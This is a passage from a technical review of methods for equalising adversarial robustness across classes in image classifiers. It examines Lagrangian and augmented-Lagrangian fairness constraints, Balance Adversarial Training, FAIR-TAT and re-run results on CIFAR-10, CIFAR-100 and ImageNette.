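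Part of that growth is a floor effect, though. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 16/255, a ResNet18 trained at 4/255 has an average robust accuracy of only 3.5%, which leaves little room for classes to differ. Training at 16/255 raises the average to 22.5% and the standard deviation across classes from 3.2 to 11.3 points, but the ratio of standard deviation to average falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

FAT reduced the variance, but not by much. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, Ma and colleagues compared it with PGD training in 24 combinations of margin, attack and test radius. The variance was lower in 23 of them and equal in one. Average robust accuracy was higher in 20 and never fell by more than half a point. In one of the better cases, with a margin of 16/255 and the 20-step attack at the same radius, the standard deviation fell from 11.3 to 10.3 points. Ma and colleagues describe a 16% reduction in variance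 as typical, which is about an 8% reduction in standard deviation.

The main results include no worst-class or clean accuracies and no repeated runs. They use test radii of 16/255 and 20/255, so they are not comparable with FRL's results at 8/255.

### Fixed coefficients and adaptive multipliers

One reason for the small effect may be the way a fixed penalty distributes weight. Differentiating the FAT objective gives the weight that training puts on class i when classes are equally large:

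$$w_i=\frac{1+2\beta\big(R_{\text{adv}}(f,i)-\bar R_{\text{adv}}(f)\big)}{Y}$$

With ten classes and β = 0.5, a class whose loss is 1.0 above the mean has a weight of 0.2, twice the usual amount. If its excess loss falls to 0.5, its weight falls to 0.15. If the gap closed, all the weights would be equal again, and training would go back to favouring the easy classes. A fixed penalty can therefore shrink a gap that ordinary training produces, but some of the gap has to remain to maintain the extra weight. A multiplier keeps its value when the class reaches its limit, so it can maintain the extra weight without a remaining gap.

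The penalty also lowers the weight of a class whose loss is below the mean. With a large β, that weight becomes negative, so FAT can level down more directly than FRL, whose constraints are one-sided.

An adaptive multiplier also lets the user set the acceptable gap directly, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training. With a fixed coefficient, the user has to guess how large a gap each β will leave and search for a suitable value. It is less clear that adaptive multipliers produce better networks.

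The most direct comparison comes from Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, who minimise the average loss under attack while keeping the average clean loss below a cap ρ. They place no constraint on any class. Their method is primal-dual, which means that it alternates between the network's weights (the primal variables) and the multiplier (the dual variable). After each training step on attacked and clean images, the multiplier changes by

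$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\eta\,(\text{average clean loss}-\rho)\big)$$

In their plots, ν rises early in training, while the clean loss is over the cap, and then falls, which lets training focus on robustness. They also ran the method with ν fixed at each of ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. The table gives accuracies in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
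|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| Adaptive multiplier, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Adaptive multiplier, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| Adaptive multiplier, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| Fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed ν = 0.5 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| Fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

Robey and colleagues conclude that the method's strong robustness depends on adapting the multiplier, but their results support this only weakly. A fixed weight of 0.1 beats the adaptive version with ρ = 0.5 on both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with the adaptive version at ρ = 0.8, it has 1.4 points more clean accuracy and 0.6 points less robust accuracy. The adaptive version reaches higher robust accuracy than any fixed weight tested, but robustness rises as the fixed weight falls, and the comparison includes no weights below 0.1.

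### What Lagrangian training can guarantee

Adaptive multipliers have a second attraction, which is that theorems exist about where they lead. A small example shows what such a theorem has to overcome. Suppose training can produce only two networks. Network A has an error of 20% but is 10 points over a fairness limit. Network B has an error of 30% and is 10 points inside the limit. With a multiplier φ, the Lagrangians are

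$$L_A=0.20+0.10\,\phi,\qquad L_B=0.30-0.10\,\phi$$

If φ is below 0.5, training selects A, which breaks the limit, so φ rises. If φ is above 0.5, training selects B, and φ falls. The multiplier stays near 0.5 while training alternates between the two networks, so whether the final network is fair depends on when training stops. At φ = 0.5 both networks have a Lagrangian of 0.25, but the best network that meets the limit has an error of 0.30, which leaves a duality gap of 0.05.

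Agarwal and colleagues get around this with their randomised mixture. Using A for half the predictions and B for the other half gives an error of 25% and meets the limit exactly. They prove that their mixture has nearly the lowest error possible under the constraints, and that it exceeds each tolerance by at most

$$\frac{1+2\nu}{B}$$

plus sampling error. B is the cap on the sum of the multipliers, and ν now measures how far the game is from equilibrium. For this bound to keep the excess within 5 points, B must be at least 20. FRL's natural-error multipliers would sum to less than 0.5 even if no class improved. With a cap that low, the bound would be over 200 percentage points, which is no guarantee at all.

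A mixture is awkward to deploy because it requires storing many networks and can give different answers for the same image. When there are very few constraints, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of multipliers and choosing one classifier. FRL has twenty constraints, so even three values per multiplier would require about 3.5 billion training runs.

Large networks may make the mixture unnecessary. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, prove that the duality gap is small if the network can closely imitate any function in some convex set. In a convex set, the average of A's and B's outputs is also a member. If the loss is convex in the outputs, that averaged function does at least as well as the mixture, and a rich enough network can come close to it. Apart from sampling error, their bound on the gap is

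$$(1+\|\phi^\ast\|_1)\,M\,\nu$$

where ν is now the largest error of imitation, M limits how fast the loss can change, and ‖φ*‖₁ is the sum of the best multipliers, which grows as the constraints get harder to meet.

A small duality gap means that the Lagrangian has nearly the right value, but the network at the end of training may still violate the constraints. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) train a network on COMPAS, a dataset of defendants' records used to predict reoffending. Their constraints limit how much a prediction may change when the person's recorded gender or race changes. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations.

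They then prove a bound on the size of such violations. The bound grows with the square root of the imitation error and with the square root of the number of constraints, so halving it by better imitation requires cutting the imitation error to a quarter. In their experiment, increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. The last network also did about as well as a random mixture of all the networks from the later part of training. Violations can thus be frequent but small, which may be good enough for a constraint with some slack.

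### Steadier multipliers

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier term. For an objective R and a constraint g ≤ 0, it is

$$L=R+\frac{1}{2\mu}\Big(\max(0,\;\phi+\mu g)^2-\phi^2\Big)$$

When the constraint is violated, this equals R + φg + (μ/2)g². In the example above, with φ = 0 and μ = 30, network A's total is 0.20 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.35 and network B's is 0.30. Training picks B, the multiplier stays at zero, and the output stops flipping. The duality gap also closes because 0.30 is the lowest error that meets the limit. Any μ above 20 has the same effect here.

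Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, prove that this works more generally and test it on COMPAS, without attacks. With the same settings for both methods, the multipliers oscillated under the plain Lagrangian and were much steadier under the augmented one. The augmented method's last network was also slightly more accurate and met the constraints better. Randomly mixing the plain method's networks gave comparable results, so the augmented method's main advantage is that it needs only one network.

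Their theorem needs neither convex losses nor a rich network, but it does require the set of network weights that nearly meet the constraints and have a low loss to be bounded. A network with ReLU activations fails this condition unless something else limits the size of its weights, because one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing any output, and repeat this forever.

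### How much of the theory applies to FRL

FRL meets few of these conditions. Its networks are large, so they can probably approximate other functions well. The theorems of Chamon and Ribeiro also require some network to be strictly within every limit, which is easy with FRL's smooth losses. Even a useless classifier that gives every label a probability of 10% for every image meets this requirement, because its loss is the same in all ten classes and attacks don't increase it.

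Convexity fails. FRL limits a class's error relative to the average, and with ten equal classes the constrained quantity is

$$R(f,i)-R(f)=0.9\,R(f,i)-0.1\sum_{j\ne i}R(f,j)$$

The minus sign spoils convexity even if every class's loss is convex. A separate cap on each class's loss would avoid this problem.

The training procedure also departs from the theory. The theorems assume that the network comes close to minimising the Lagrangian before each multiplier update. Chamon and Ribeiro write that their convergence guarantee no longer holds if one alternates between network and multiplier updates, although they got good results from updating the multipliers once per epoch. Xu and colleagues alternate, and they update the multipliers using error rates but train the network on smooth losses, so the two updates do not optimise quite the same objective. The theorems do not cover remargining at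 all.

This means that no existing theorem guarantees fairness across classes at the end of an FRL run, which is consistent with the unmet limits on test data. It does not show that FRL cannot work.

### A budget for a demographic gap

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) combines PGD training with an augmented Lagrangian. Its fairness constraint covers two demographic groups, men and women, rather than output classes, so the results don't directly apply to classes such as cats and cars.

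The data are 45,222 records from Adult Income, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model doesn't see the person's sex, but training uses it to compute the gap. An attack may change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

The constraint limits demographic disparity, the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model predicts to be high earners. For training, Rivas and Frank use a smooth version based on predicted probabilities for attacked records:

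$$q=\text{mean probability for men}-\text{mean probability for women},\qquad g=q^2-b$$

The budget b is in squared units, so b = 0.015 allows a gap of √0.015, or about 12 points. Within an epoch, training minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\phi\,g+\frac{\mu}{2}\max(0,g)^2$$

and at the end of each epoch it updates

$$\phi\leftarrow\max(0,\;\phi+g),\qquad \mu\leftarrow 2\mu\ \text{ if } g>0 \text{ and } g>\tfrac14\max(0,g_{\text{previous}})$$

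starting from φ = 0 and μ = 1. The second rule doubles the quadratic penalty unless the last epoch removed at least three quarters of the violation.

This pressure grows much faster than FRL's. If the gap stayed at 19 points with b = 0.015, g would be 0.021 in every epoch. After ten epochs, φ would be 0.21 and μ would have doubled nine times to 512. The combined pressure on g, φ + μg, would be about 11, nearly all of it from the quadratic term.

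Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with five budgets and three random seeds. They kept only models from epochs that met the budget on the validation data, and all 30 constrained runs had at least one such epoch. This is a better record than FRL's, but the task was easier because it had one constraint instead of twenty and a much smaller model. The results below are for the middle budget, b = 0.015, under the strongest attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. The true-positive gap is the share of high-earning men whom the model identifies minus the same share for women.

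| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy (%) | Disparity (points) | True-positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | ordinary | 64.1 | 23.9 | +14.0 |
| Logistic regression | PGD | 71.9 | 19.2 | +16.1 |
| Logistic regression | PGD with budget | 67.3 | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Neural network | ordinary | 62.8 | 24.2 | +6.4 |
| Neural network | PGD | 74.2 | 18.9 | +9.9 |
| Neural network | PGD with budget | 71.1 | 9.6 | −9.8 |

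PGD training alone kept the attack from widening the disparity much, but it barely changed the models' existing disparity of 18 to 19 points on clean data. The budget reduced the disparity under attack by about half, but it also lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points for the logistic regression and 3.1 for the neural network.

Most of the improvement came from levelling down. On clean data, the share of men whom the logistic regression predicted to be high earners fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only 1.0 points. For the neural network, the share fell by 6.4 points for men and rose by 1.8 points for women.

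Tighter budgets also reversed the true-positive gap. As b fell from 0.025 to 0.005, the gap under the strongest attack went from +9.8 to −19.9 points for the logistic regression and from +1.8 to −22.5 for the neural network. At the tightest budget, the logistic regression's disparity was almost zero, but its balanced accuracy was 59.0%, lower than with ordinary training.

The reversal follows from unequal base rates. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the low earners in each group. If it must flag 12% of each group overall, it identifies 28% of high-earning men and 75% of high-earning women. Rivas and Frank prove that, in general, a disparity of zero is compatible with any true-positive gap from −100 to +100 points. The location of the reversal is uncertain because the gap varied by about 5 points between seeds, and six of the 24 individual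 paths never crossed zero.

The training attack was weaker than its nominal size of 0.3 because it took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so no field could move by more than 0.10. Rivas and Frank also did not compare the adaptive budget with a fixed fairness weight, which they name as a missing control. Their experiment shows that a budget can work inside PGD training, but not that it works because of the augmented Lagrangian.

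### Augmented Lagrangians for class errors

The obvious next step is to apply the same method to FRL's constraints on natural and boundary error. One search of the preprint server arXiv found no work that does this, though a wider search might. The closest match besides FRL was *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), which also splits robust error into natural and boundary error. According to that paper, fairness constraints can move samples closer to the decision boundary, which makes them easier to attack. The paper appears to deal with protected groups, but the same could happen to a class if training lowers only its natural error.

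If FRL used a quadratic penalty with μ = 10, a class 10 points over its limit would immediately get a pressure of 1.0. FRL's existing schedule accumulates about 0.22 over a whole run.

It would respond just as strongly to noise. With FRL's 300 validation images per class, the usual sampling error of 2.8 points would move the pressure by 0.28. Computing the penalty on training batches, as Rivas and Frank do for their two groups, would add more noise. A batch of 128 images has about 13 per class, so each class's measured error rate would typically be off by 14 points. Some class would look far over its limit in almost every batch, even if all ten had the same true error. A class-wise version would therefore need much larger batches or running averages of the class errors.

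## Balance Adversarial Training

FRL and related methods measure how badly the network does on each class and then change that class's weight or margin. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, argue that class weights don't address the cause of the gap between classes, which they conjecture is the way adversarial training generates adversarial examples. Their alternative, Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), changes where the attack on each training image stops and what the network learns from the resulting image. It uses no class weights, tolerances or validation images.

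Balance Adversarial Training also objects that FRL helps weak classes at the expense of strong ones. The paper's re-run of FRL supports this for natural error. With a 7-point tolerance, however, FRL lowered average robust error from 52.90% to 51.26%, and the paper's text reports this 1.64-point drop as a rise.

### Two imbalances

Source-class imbalance means that some classes need more attack steps than others before the network misclassifies their images. Sun and colleagues measured it on a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. They ran an attack with 1,000 small steps of 0.4/255 within the usual budget of 8/255 and averaged the number of steps to misclassification in each class. As an alternative measure, they ran ten steps of 2/255 and counted the images the network still classified correctly. Classes that took more steps on average also had higher robust accuracy.

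That correlation is almost automatic. If the attack has at most N steps, a class's average step count is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\Pr\big[\text{the network is still right after } t \text{ steps}\big]$$

and each term is the class's accuracy under an attack of t steps. Suppose an image that survives all 1,000 steps counts as 1,000, and the other images fail after 15 steps on average. With the robust accuracies of the 2021 network, car (65.7%) would average about 662 steps and cat (17.3%) about 185. The step count is then little more than robust accuracy in other units. Sun and colleagues write themselves that the ten-step measure "represents the very notion of robust fairness". Source-class imbalance describes the problem, but it is not independent evidence of a cause.

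Untargeted attacks aim for any wrong label, but the wrong labels they produce are concentrated in a few classes, which is called target-class imbalance. To measure it, Sun and colleagues sum each column of the confusion matrix to count the attacked images that receive each label, then compute how far this distribution is from uniform. The classes predicted most often for attacked images tend to have the lowest robust accuracy.

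This finding is more informative because cat images produce the most errors, and none of those errors can be predictions of "cat". If each class's robust errors in the 2021 network were spread evenly over the other nine labels, cat would receive 9.4% of all errors and car 10.4%. A surplus for cat therefore reflects a real tendency to mislabel other images as cat.

The link between how weak a class is and how often it is a target is still only a correlation, and similarity between classes could explain both. If cats and dogs look alike, attacks will make the model mistake each for the other, which makes both classes weak and both frequent targets. Airplane is also an exception to the pattern. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) examined robust CIFAR-10 models from a public benchmark and found that many misclassified images were assigned to cat, but many were also assigned to airplane,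 which is one of the easier classes.

### Stopping at the decision boundary

BAT handles each training image separately:

1. Store the original image in two slots, x_c and x_w. Add a little random noise to a working copy.
2. If the network misclassifies the working copy, stop.
3. Otherwise, store the working copy in x_c, as the last correct version so far.
4. Take one PGD step and store the result in x_w.
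5. Return to step 2, unless the attack has already taken ten steps.

Each PGD step raises the divergence between the predictions for the working copy and the original image, as in TRADES. When the attack succeeds, x_c is the last version the network classified correctly and x_w is the first it misclassified. Each step changes a pixel value by at most 2/255, within a total budget of 8/255, so x_c and x_w differ by at most 2/255 per pixel value and lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Sun and colleagues reason that excessive perturbations are hard for a network to fit, and that examples near the boundary are easier to learn and equally hard for every class.

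If the network misclassifies the original image, BAT skips the attack and uses the original as both x_c and x_w, whereas PGD training would attack it at full strength. Hard classes have the most such images, so skipping the attack probably lowers their natural error. If the network still classifies an image correctly after all ten attack steps, x_c is the image after nine steps and x_w is the image after ten, even though x_w is meant to be misclassified.

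BAT sets attack strength for each image individually, without using information about the class as a whole, although Sun and colleagues describe it as balancing the attack on each class. A cat photograph far from the decision boundary gets as strong an attack as a car photograph equally far from it. Cats get weaker attacks on average only because more of them lie near the boundary. FRL's remargining instead gives weak classes stronger attacks, and later methods still differ on which classes should get the stronger attacks.

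The perturbation used to attack an image can grow during training. If training moves the decision boundary away from a cat image that was misclassified at 4/255, the next attack on it needs a larger perturbation. But if the boundary stays where it is, the network never trains on that image at 8/255, the radius used for testing.

### The loss, followed through two images

The first part of the loss deals with source-class imbalance. It has the form of TRADES, with cross-entropy on the last correct version in place of the clean image, and the divergence term on the first wrong version:

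$$L_{\text{source}}=\text{CE}\big(f(x_c),y\big)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_w)\big)$$

The second part deals with target-class imbalance. It pulls the predictions for both versions towards the uniform distribution U, which gives every class the same probability:

$$L_{\text{target}}=\text{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f(x_c)\big)+\text{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f(x_w)\big)$$

BAT minimises the sum of both parts over all images:

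$$L=L_{\text{source}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{target}}$$

The main text gives no values for the weights α and β. The following example uses α = 0.1 and β = 1, with made-up probabilities for ten classes.

For example, a network might give a cat photograph that is easy to attack 50% cat, 34% dog and 2% for each other class. After one step the probabilities are 45% cat and 39% dog. After two steps they are 40% cat and 44% dog, and the attack stops because dog is now more likely than cat. The network might give a car photograph that is hard to attack 91% car and 1% for each other class. After nine steps it still gives this photograph 64% car and 28% truck, and after ten steps 63% car and 29% truck.

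| Part of the loss | Cat image | Car image |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on x_c | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Divergence between x and x_w | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Uniform terms, times 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Total | 1.02 | 1.06 |

The two images contribute about equally. They would not under PGD training, which always uses the fully attacked image. If ten steps reduced the predicted probability of the cat class to 15%, the cat's loss would be 1.90, while the car's would be 0.46. BAT puts less pressure on the network for the cat and more for the car. Sun and colleagues intend this when they refer to examples of similar difficulty, but it also means that BAT puts less pressure than PGD training on the images where robustness is lowest.

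### What the uniform term does

The uniform term closely resembles label smoothing, an old technique that replaces the label "100% cat" with something like "92% cat and a little of everything else". For the last correct version the match is exact. With ten classes,

$$\text{CE}\big(f(x_c),y\big)+\alpha\,\text{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f(x_c)\big)=(1+\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x_c),\tilde y\big)-\alpha\log 10$$

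where the smoothed label ỹ is a mixture of the true label, with weight 1/(1+α), and the uniform distribution, with weight α/(1+α). For α = 0.1, the true class gets 91.8% and each other class 0.9%. This relies on U standing first in the divergence. The equations in both versions of the paper omit the separator between the two distributions, but Sun and colleagues print it, with U first, in the ablation table of the conference version.

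The term addresses target-class imbalance only indirectly. The imbalance is measured across many images, too many of which end up as "cat", but the term flattens the prediction for each image separately. Suppose the network gives a dog photograph 60% dog, 30% cat and 1.25% for each other class. Moving this prediction a tenth of the way towards uniform gives 55% dog, 28% cat and about 2% for each other class. Cat is still by far the second most likely class, and an attack will still end there. A penalty on the average prediction over a batch of attacked images would fit the definition of the imbalance better. The main results include neither the distribution of target classes nor the step counts after BAT training, so it is unclear whether either imbalance shrank.

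The theoretical argument for the term has a gap. Sun and colleagues start from a lemma about classifiers that keep a measure of unfairness below a tolerance τ, and approximate that measure by

$$C(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(\delta_i-\hat\delta_i\big)\,d_\theta(x_i)$$

Here δ_i is the perturbation of image i, δ̂_i is the average perturbation over different numbers of attack steps, and d_θ(x_i) is the image's distance from the decision boundary. They argue that perturbations ending near the boundary are closer to that average than full-strength ones are, which makes the fairness penalty smaller. This is a reason to train on boundary examples, but the argument includes no step from C to uniform predictions, and neither C nor τ appears in the final loss.

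Flatter predictions can also make a network look more robust than it is. A PGD attack on cross-entropy follows the gradient

$$\nabla_x\,\text{CE}=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x(z_k-z_y)$$

where z_k is the network's raw score for class k and p_k its probability. The attack therefore pushes towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to its probability. In the dog example, cat carries 75% of the total weight before smoothing and 62% after it. The attack becomes less focused on the nearest rival and may fail more often, even if the decision boundary has not moved. Attacks that aim at one rival class at a time don't have this weakness, and AutoAttack includes such attacks as well as one that needs no gradients.

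### Results against PGD training and TRADES

Sun and colleagues tested BAT with a 20-step PGD attack on cross-entropy at 8/255. The errors in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Average natural | Worst natural | Average boundary | Worst boundary | Average robust | Worst robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 13.4 | 31.4 | 39.5 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 81.2 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 12.8 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 57.8 | 51.7 | 79.7 |
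| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 15.8 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 73.8 |
| BAT | 12.9 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 70.3 |

BAT lowered worst-class robust error by 10.9 points compared with PGD training, and by 3.5 points compared with TRADES at 1/λ = 6. A plot of the individual classes shows large improvements for bird, cat and deer, and similar or better results for the others. The paper's text gives BAT an 8.42-point advantage in average robust error over TRADES at 1/λ = 1, but the table gives 7.25. The 8.42 figure is the advantage over PGD training.

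BAT's average advantage over TRADES at 1/λ = 6 is almost entirely in natural error, which is 2.9 points lower, while boundary error is the same to within 0.03 points. The gap between classes barely changes, with the worst class's robust error 25.8 points above the average for BAT and 26.4 for TRADES. BAT therefore improves the whole network, including its weakest class, more than it equalizes the classes. It fails both of FRL's limits, since its worst natural and boundary errors are each about 13 points above average.

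Results were closer on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives the average error and then the worst-class error.

| Method | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, robust | ImageNette, natural | ImageNette, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 40.4 / 80 | 77.4 / 98 | 34.3 / 46.1 | 67.2 / 84.2 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 40.1 / 79 | 78.2 / 99 | 27.2 / 39.6 | 63.8 / 83.4 |
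| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 44.1 / 81 | 72.9 / 97 | 30.0 / 41.1 | 57.4 / 81.9 |
| BAT | 40.3 / 79 | 70.9 / 94 | 26.8 / 39.3 | 57.0 / 80.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the worst-class error falls from 97% to 94%, a difference of three test images. BAT's average robust error there is uncertain, because its natural error of 40.25% and boundary error of 28.68% add up to 68.93%, not the printed 70.93%. Either figure is lower than that of TRADES. On ImageNette, BAT's robust error is lower than that of TRADES at 1/λ = 6 by 0.4 points on average and 1.8 points in the worst class, but its average boundary error is higher, at 30.2% against 27.4%.

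None of these tables includes repeated runs. Two nominally identical networks differed so much in the 2021 experiments that the smaller advantages could be luck.

Two methods related to BAT treat images individually. Friendly Adversarial Training stops the attack soon after the image is misclassified. It is unrelated to Ma and colleagues' variance penalty, which is also abbreviated FAT. GAIRAT gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the worst-class robust error was 83.2% for Friendly Adversarial Training, 79.3% for GAIRAT and 70.3% for BAT. Sun and colleagues conclude that the first two methods are insufficient because they don't deal with target classes. They state in their caption that BAT performs best on all metrics, but Friendly Adversarial Training has a slightly lower average natural error (12.54% against 12.91%).

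### Taking BAT apart

Sun and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the loss, again on CIFAR-10. "Boundary versions" means x_c and x_w. In the last row, the source-class part of the loss uses the clean image and the fully attacked image, as in TRADES. All figures are error rates in percent.

| Source-class part uses | Uniform term applies to | Average natural | Worst natural | Average robust | Worst robust |
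|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boundary versions | nothing | 15.0 | 28.8 | 47.9 | 73.9 |
| boundary versions | x_c | 16.7 | 30.8 | 46.1 | 74.5 |
| boundary versions | x_w | 17.5 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 70.3 |
| boundary versions | fully attacked image | 17.5 | 37.2 | 44.1 | 72.8 |
| boundary versions | x_c and x_w (BAT) | 12.9 | 25.9 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| clean and fully attacked image | x_c and x_w | 16.7 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 77.7 |

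Neither part of BAT improves the weakest class's robustness by itself. Using boundary versions without the uniform term gives a worst-class robust error of 73.9%, about the same as TRADES at 1/λ = 6. Using the uniform term without boundary versions in the source-class part gives 77.7%. Combining the two lowers the error to 70.3%. The comparison with TRADES is approximate because the networks may weight the divergence term differently.

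The uniform term on x_w alone already reaches 70.3%, and its average robust error is lower than BAT's. Adding the term on x_c does not improve robust error but lowers worst-class natural error from 36.2% to 25.9%. Strangely, either term alone raises average natural error, by 1.7 or 2.5 points, while both together lower it by 2.1, even though the terms have the same form and the two versions of an image are one attack step apart. Sun and colleagues do not explain this reversal, and it needs confirming because each row comes from one run.

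They write that the term on x_c raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. This table shows that only in comparison with the term on x_w. Compared with no uniform term at all, the term on x_c lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness. The top row also lists an average robust error of 47.90, but its components, 15.01 and 31.89, add up to 46.90.

### Re-runs and stronger attacks

Both versions of the paper refer to AutoAttack results in a supplement that neither includes, so the best available check comes from other researchers. Medi and colleagues re-ran BAT in 2024 as a baseline for their own method, and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) includes another re-run. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies rather than errors, with the average first and the worst class second. The networks are ResNet-18 or PreAct ResNet-18, and the original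 TRADES figures are for 1/λ = 6.

| Test | Method | Original | 2024 re-run | 2025 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | PGD training | 86.6 / 68.6 | 83.5 / 67.3 | 84.0 / 63.9 |
| No attack | TRADES | 84.2 / 63.7 | 81.9 / 62.9 | 81.5 / 67.6 |
| No attack | BAT | 87.1 / 74.1 | 86.5 / 73.4 | 86.7 / 72.3 |
| PGD attack | PGD training | 47.1 / 18.8 | 47.9 / 19.6 | 49.3 / 21.0 |
| PGD attack | TRADES | 52.6 / 26.2 | 53.1 / 24.3 | 51.8 / 30.4 |
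| PGD attack | BAT | 55.5 / 29.7 | 49.8 / 22.1 | 49.6 / 22.7 |
| AutoAttack | PGD training | – | 45.7 / 15.4 | 46.4 / 16.8 |
| AutoAttack | TRADES | – | 49.8 / 18.7 | 48.2 / 25.9 |
| AutoAttack | BAT | – | 44.1 / 18.7 | 48.2 / 20.7 |

The re-runs reproduce BAT's improvement on clean images but not its improvement in robustness. In all three experiments, BAT has the highest clean accuracy of the three methods, both on average and for the worst class. However, its worst-class accuracy under PGD is about 22% in both re-runs, which is below TRADES and down from almost 30% in the original. Under AutoAttack, its worst-class accuracy equals that of TRADES in one re-run and is 5.2 points lower in the other.

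A weak test attack cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2025 re-run used the same PGD attack as the original, with 20 steps of 2/255. The choice of checkpoint (the saved stage of training reported in the table) does not seem to be the cause either, because the re-run selected the checkpoint with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness, which should favour BAT if anything. The settings for α and β are another possible cause.

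PGD may overstate BAT's robustness as well. In the 2024 re-run, average accuracy was 5.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for BAT, compared with 3.3 for TRADES and 2.2 for PGD training. We would expect this larger gap if flatter predictions weaken the PGD attack, but it does not prove that the uniform term is responsible.

The 2025 AutoAttack figures for BAT are probably too high. AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the CW attack for every other adversarially trained network in that table, but BAT scored lower under CW, with 47.5% on average and 19.5% for its worst class. CW tries to make the strongest wrong class score higher than the right one. The true robust accuracy of BAT's worst class is therefore at most 19.5%. Under CW, worst-class accuracy was 19.9% for PGD training and 27.1% for TRADES.

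BAT's uniform term resembles label smoothing, which *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* tests in another experiment. Adversarial training with plain label smoothing, which treats all classes alike, gave a worst-class accuracy of 18.0% under AutoAttack, only 1.2 points more than PGD training. Varying the smoothing by class, with sharper labels for hard classes, raised it to 25.7%, while average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.1%. BAT's uniform term has the same weight for every class, so these results give little reason to expect much from it alone.

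### Removing the hard classes

Sun and colleagues also asked whether the cause lies in the dataset. They trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 without the four weakest classes (bird, cat, deer and dog), and another without four strong ones (car, frog, ship and truck). The errors in percent were:

| Training classes | Average natural | Worst natural | Average boundary | Worst boundary | Average robust | Worst robust |
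|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten | 13.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 81.2 |
| without bird, cat, deer, dog | 5.2 | 6.4 | 30.5 | 38.2 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| without car, frog, ship, truck | 17.8 | 32.6 | 40.1 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 80.5 |

The worst-class robust error fell by 32 points when the four hardest animal classes were removed, but most of that drop came from no longer counting those classes. In the 2021 network, which trained on all ten classes, the weakest of the six remaining classes was frog, at 51.5%. Retraining without the hard classes therefore improved the worst remaining class by only about 2 points and the average of the six by about 8. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ.

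Some unfairness remained even among the easy classes. The worst natural error was only 1.3 points above average, but the worst boundary error was 7.7 points above average, which would exceed FRL's 5-point tolerance.

Removing the strong classes hardly helped cat, the weakest class, whose robust error stayed above 80%. This is consistent with cat's errors coming from confusion with a few similar classes, since bird, deer and dog were still in the data. But the result could also mean that cats are simply hard to recognise. A more direct test would keep cat and remove only the classes that resemble it.

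Sun and colleagues also show a handful of test images that PGD training gets wrong and BAT gets right. These images look like training images of the wrong class. For example, a bird with spread wings against a blue background resembles a plane. The examples suggest that BAT relies less on misleading backgrounds, but a few selected images cannot establish how often this happens.

FAIR-TAT acts on target classes more directly, by choosing the target of each attack. Medi and colleagues score each class by its false positives, measured as the share of all misclassified images that the network assigns to that class. During training, they draw a target for each image in proportion to these scores, excluding the true class, and run PGD towards it. The network therefore trains most often on attacks towards classes that it often predicts wrongly, such as cat. FAIR-TAT also sets a training margin for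 each class, so comparing it with plain PGD training tests two changes at once. Worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 15.4% to 18.7% in that comparison, while average accuracy fell from 45.7% to 45.0%. A cleaner comparison adds the targeted attacks to CFA, which already adjusts margins by class. This raised worst-class accuracy from 19.3% to 24.1% and lowered the average by 0.4 points. Adding the attacks to TRADES with CFA raised worst-class accuracy by 2.7 points, but adding them to Friendly Adversarial Training with CFA lowered it by half a point and the average by 5.1 points.

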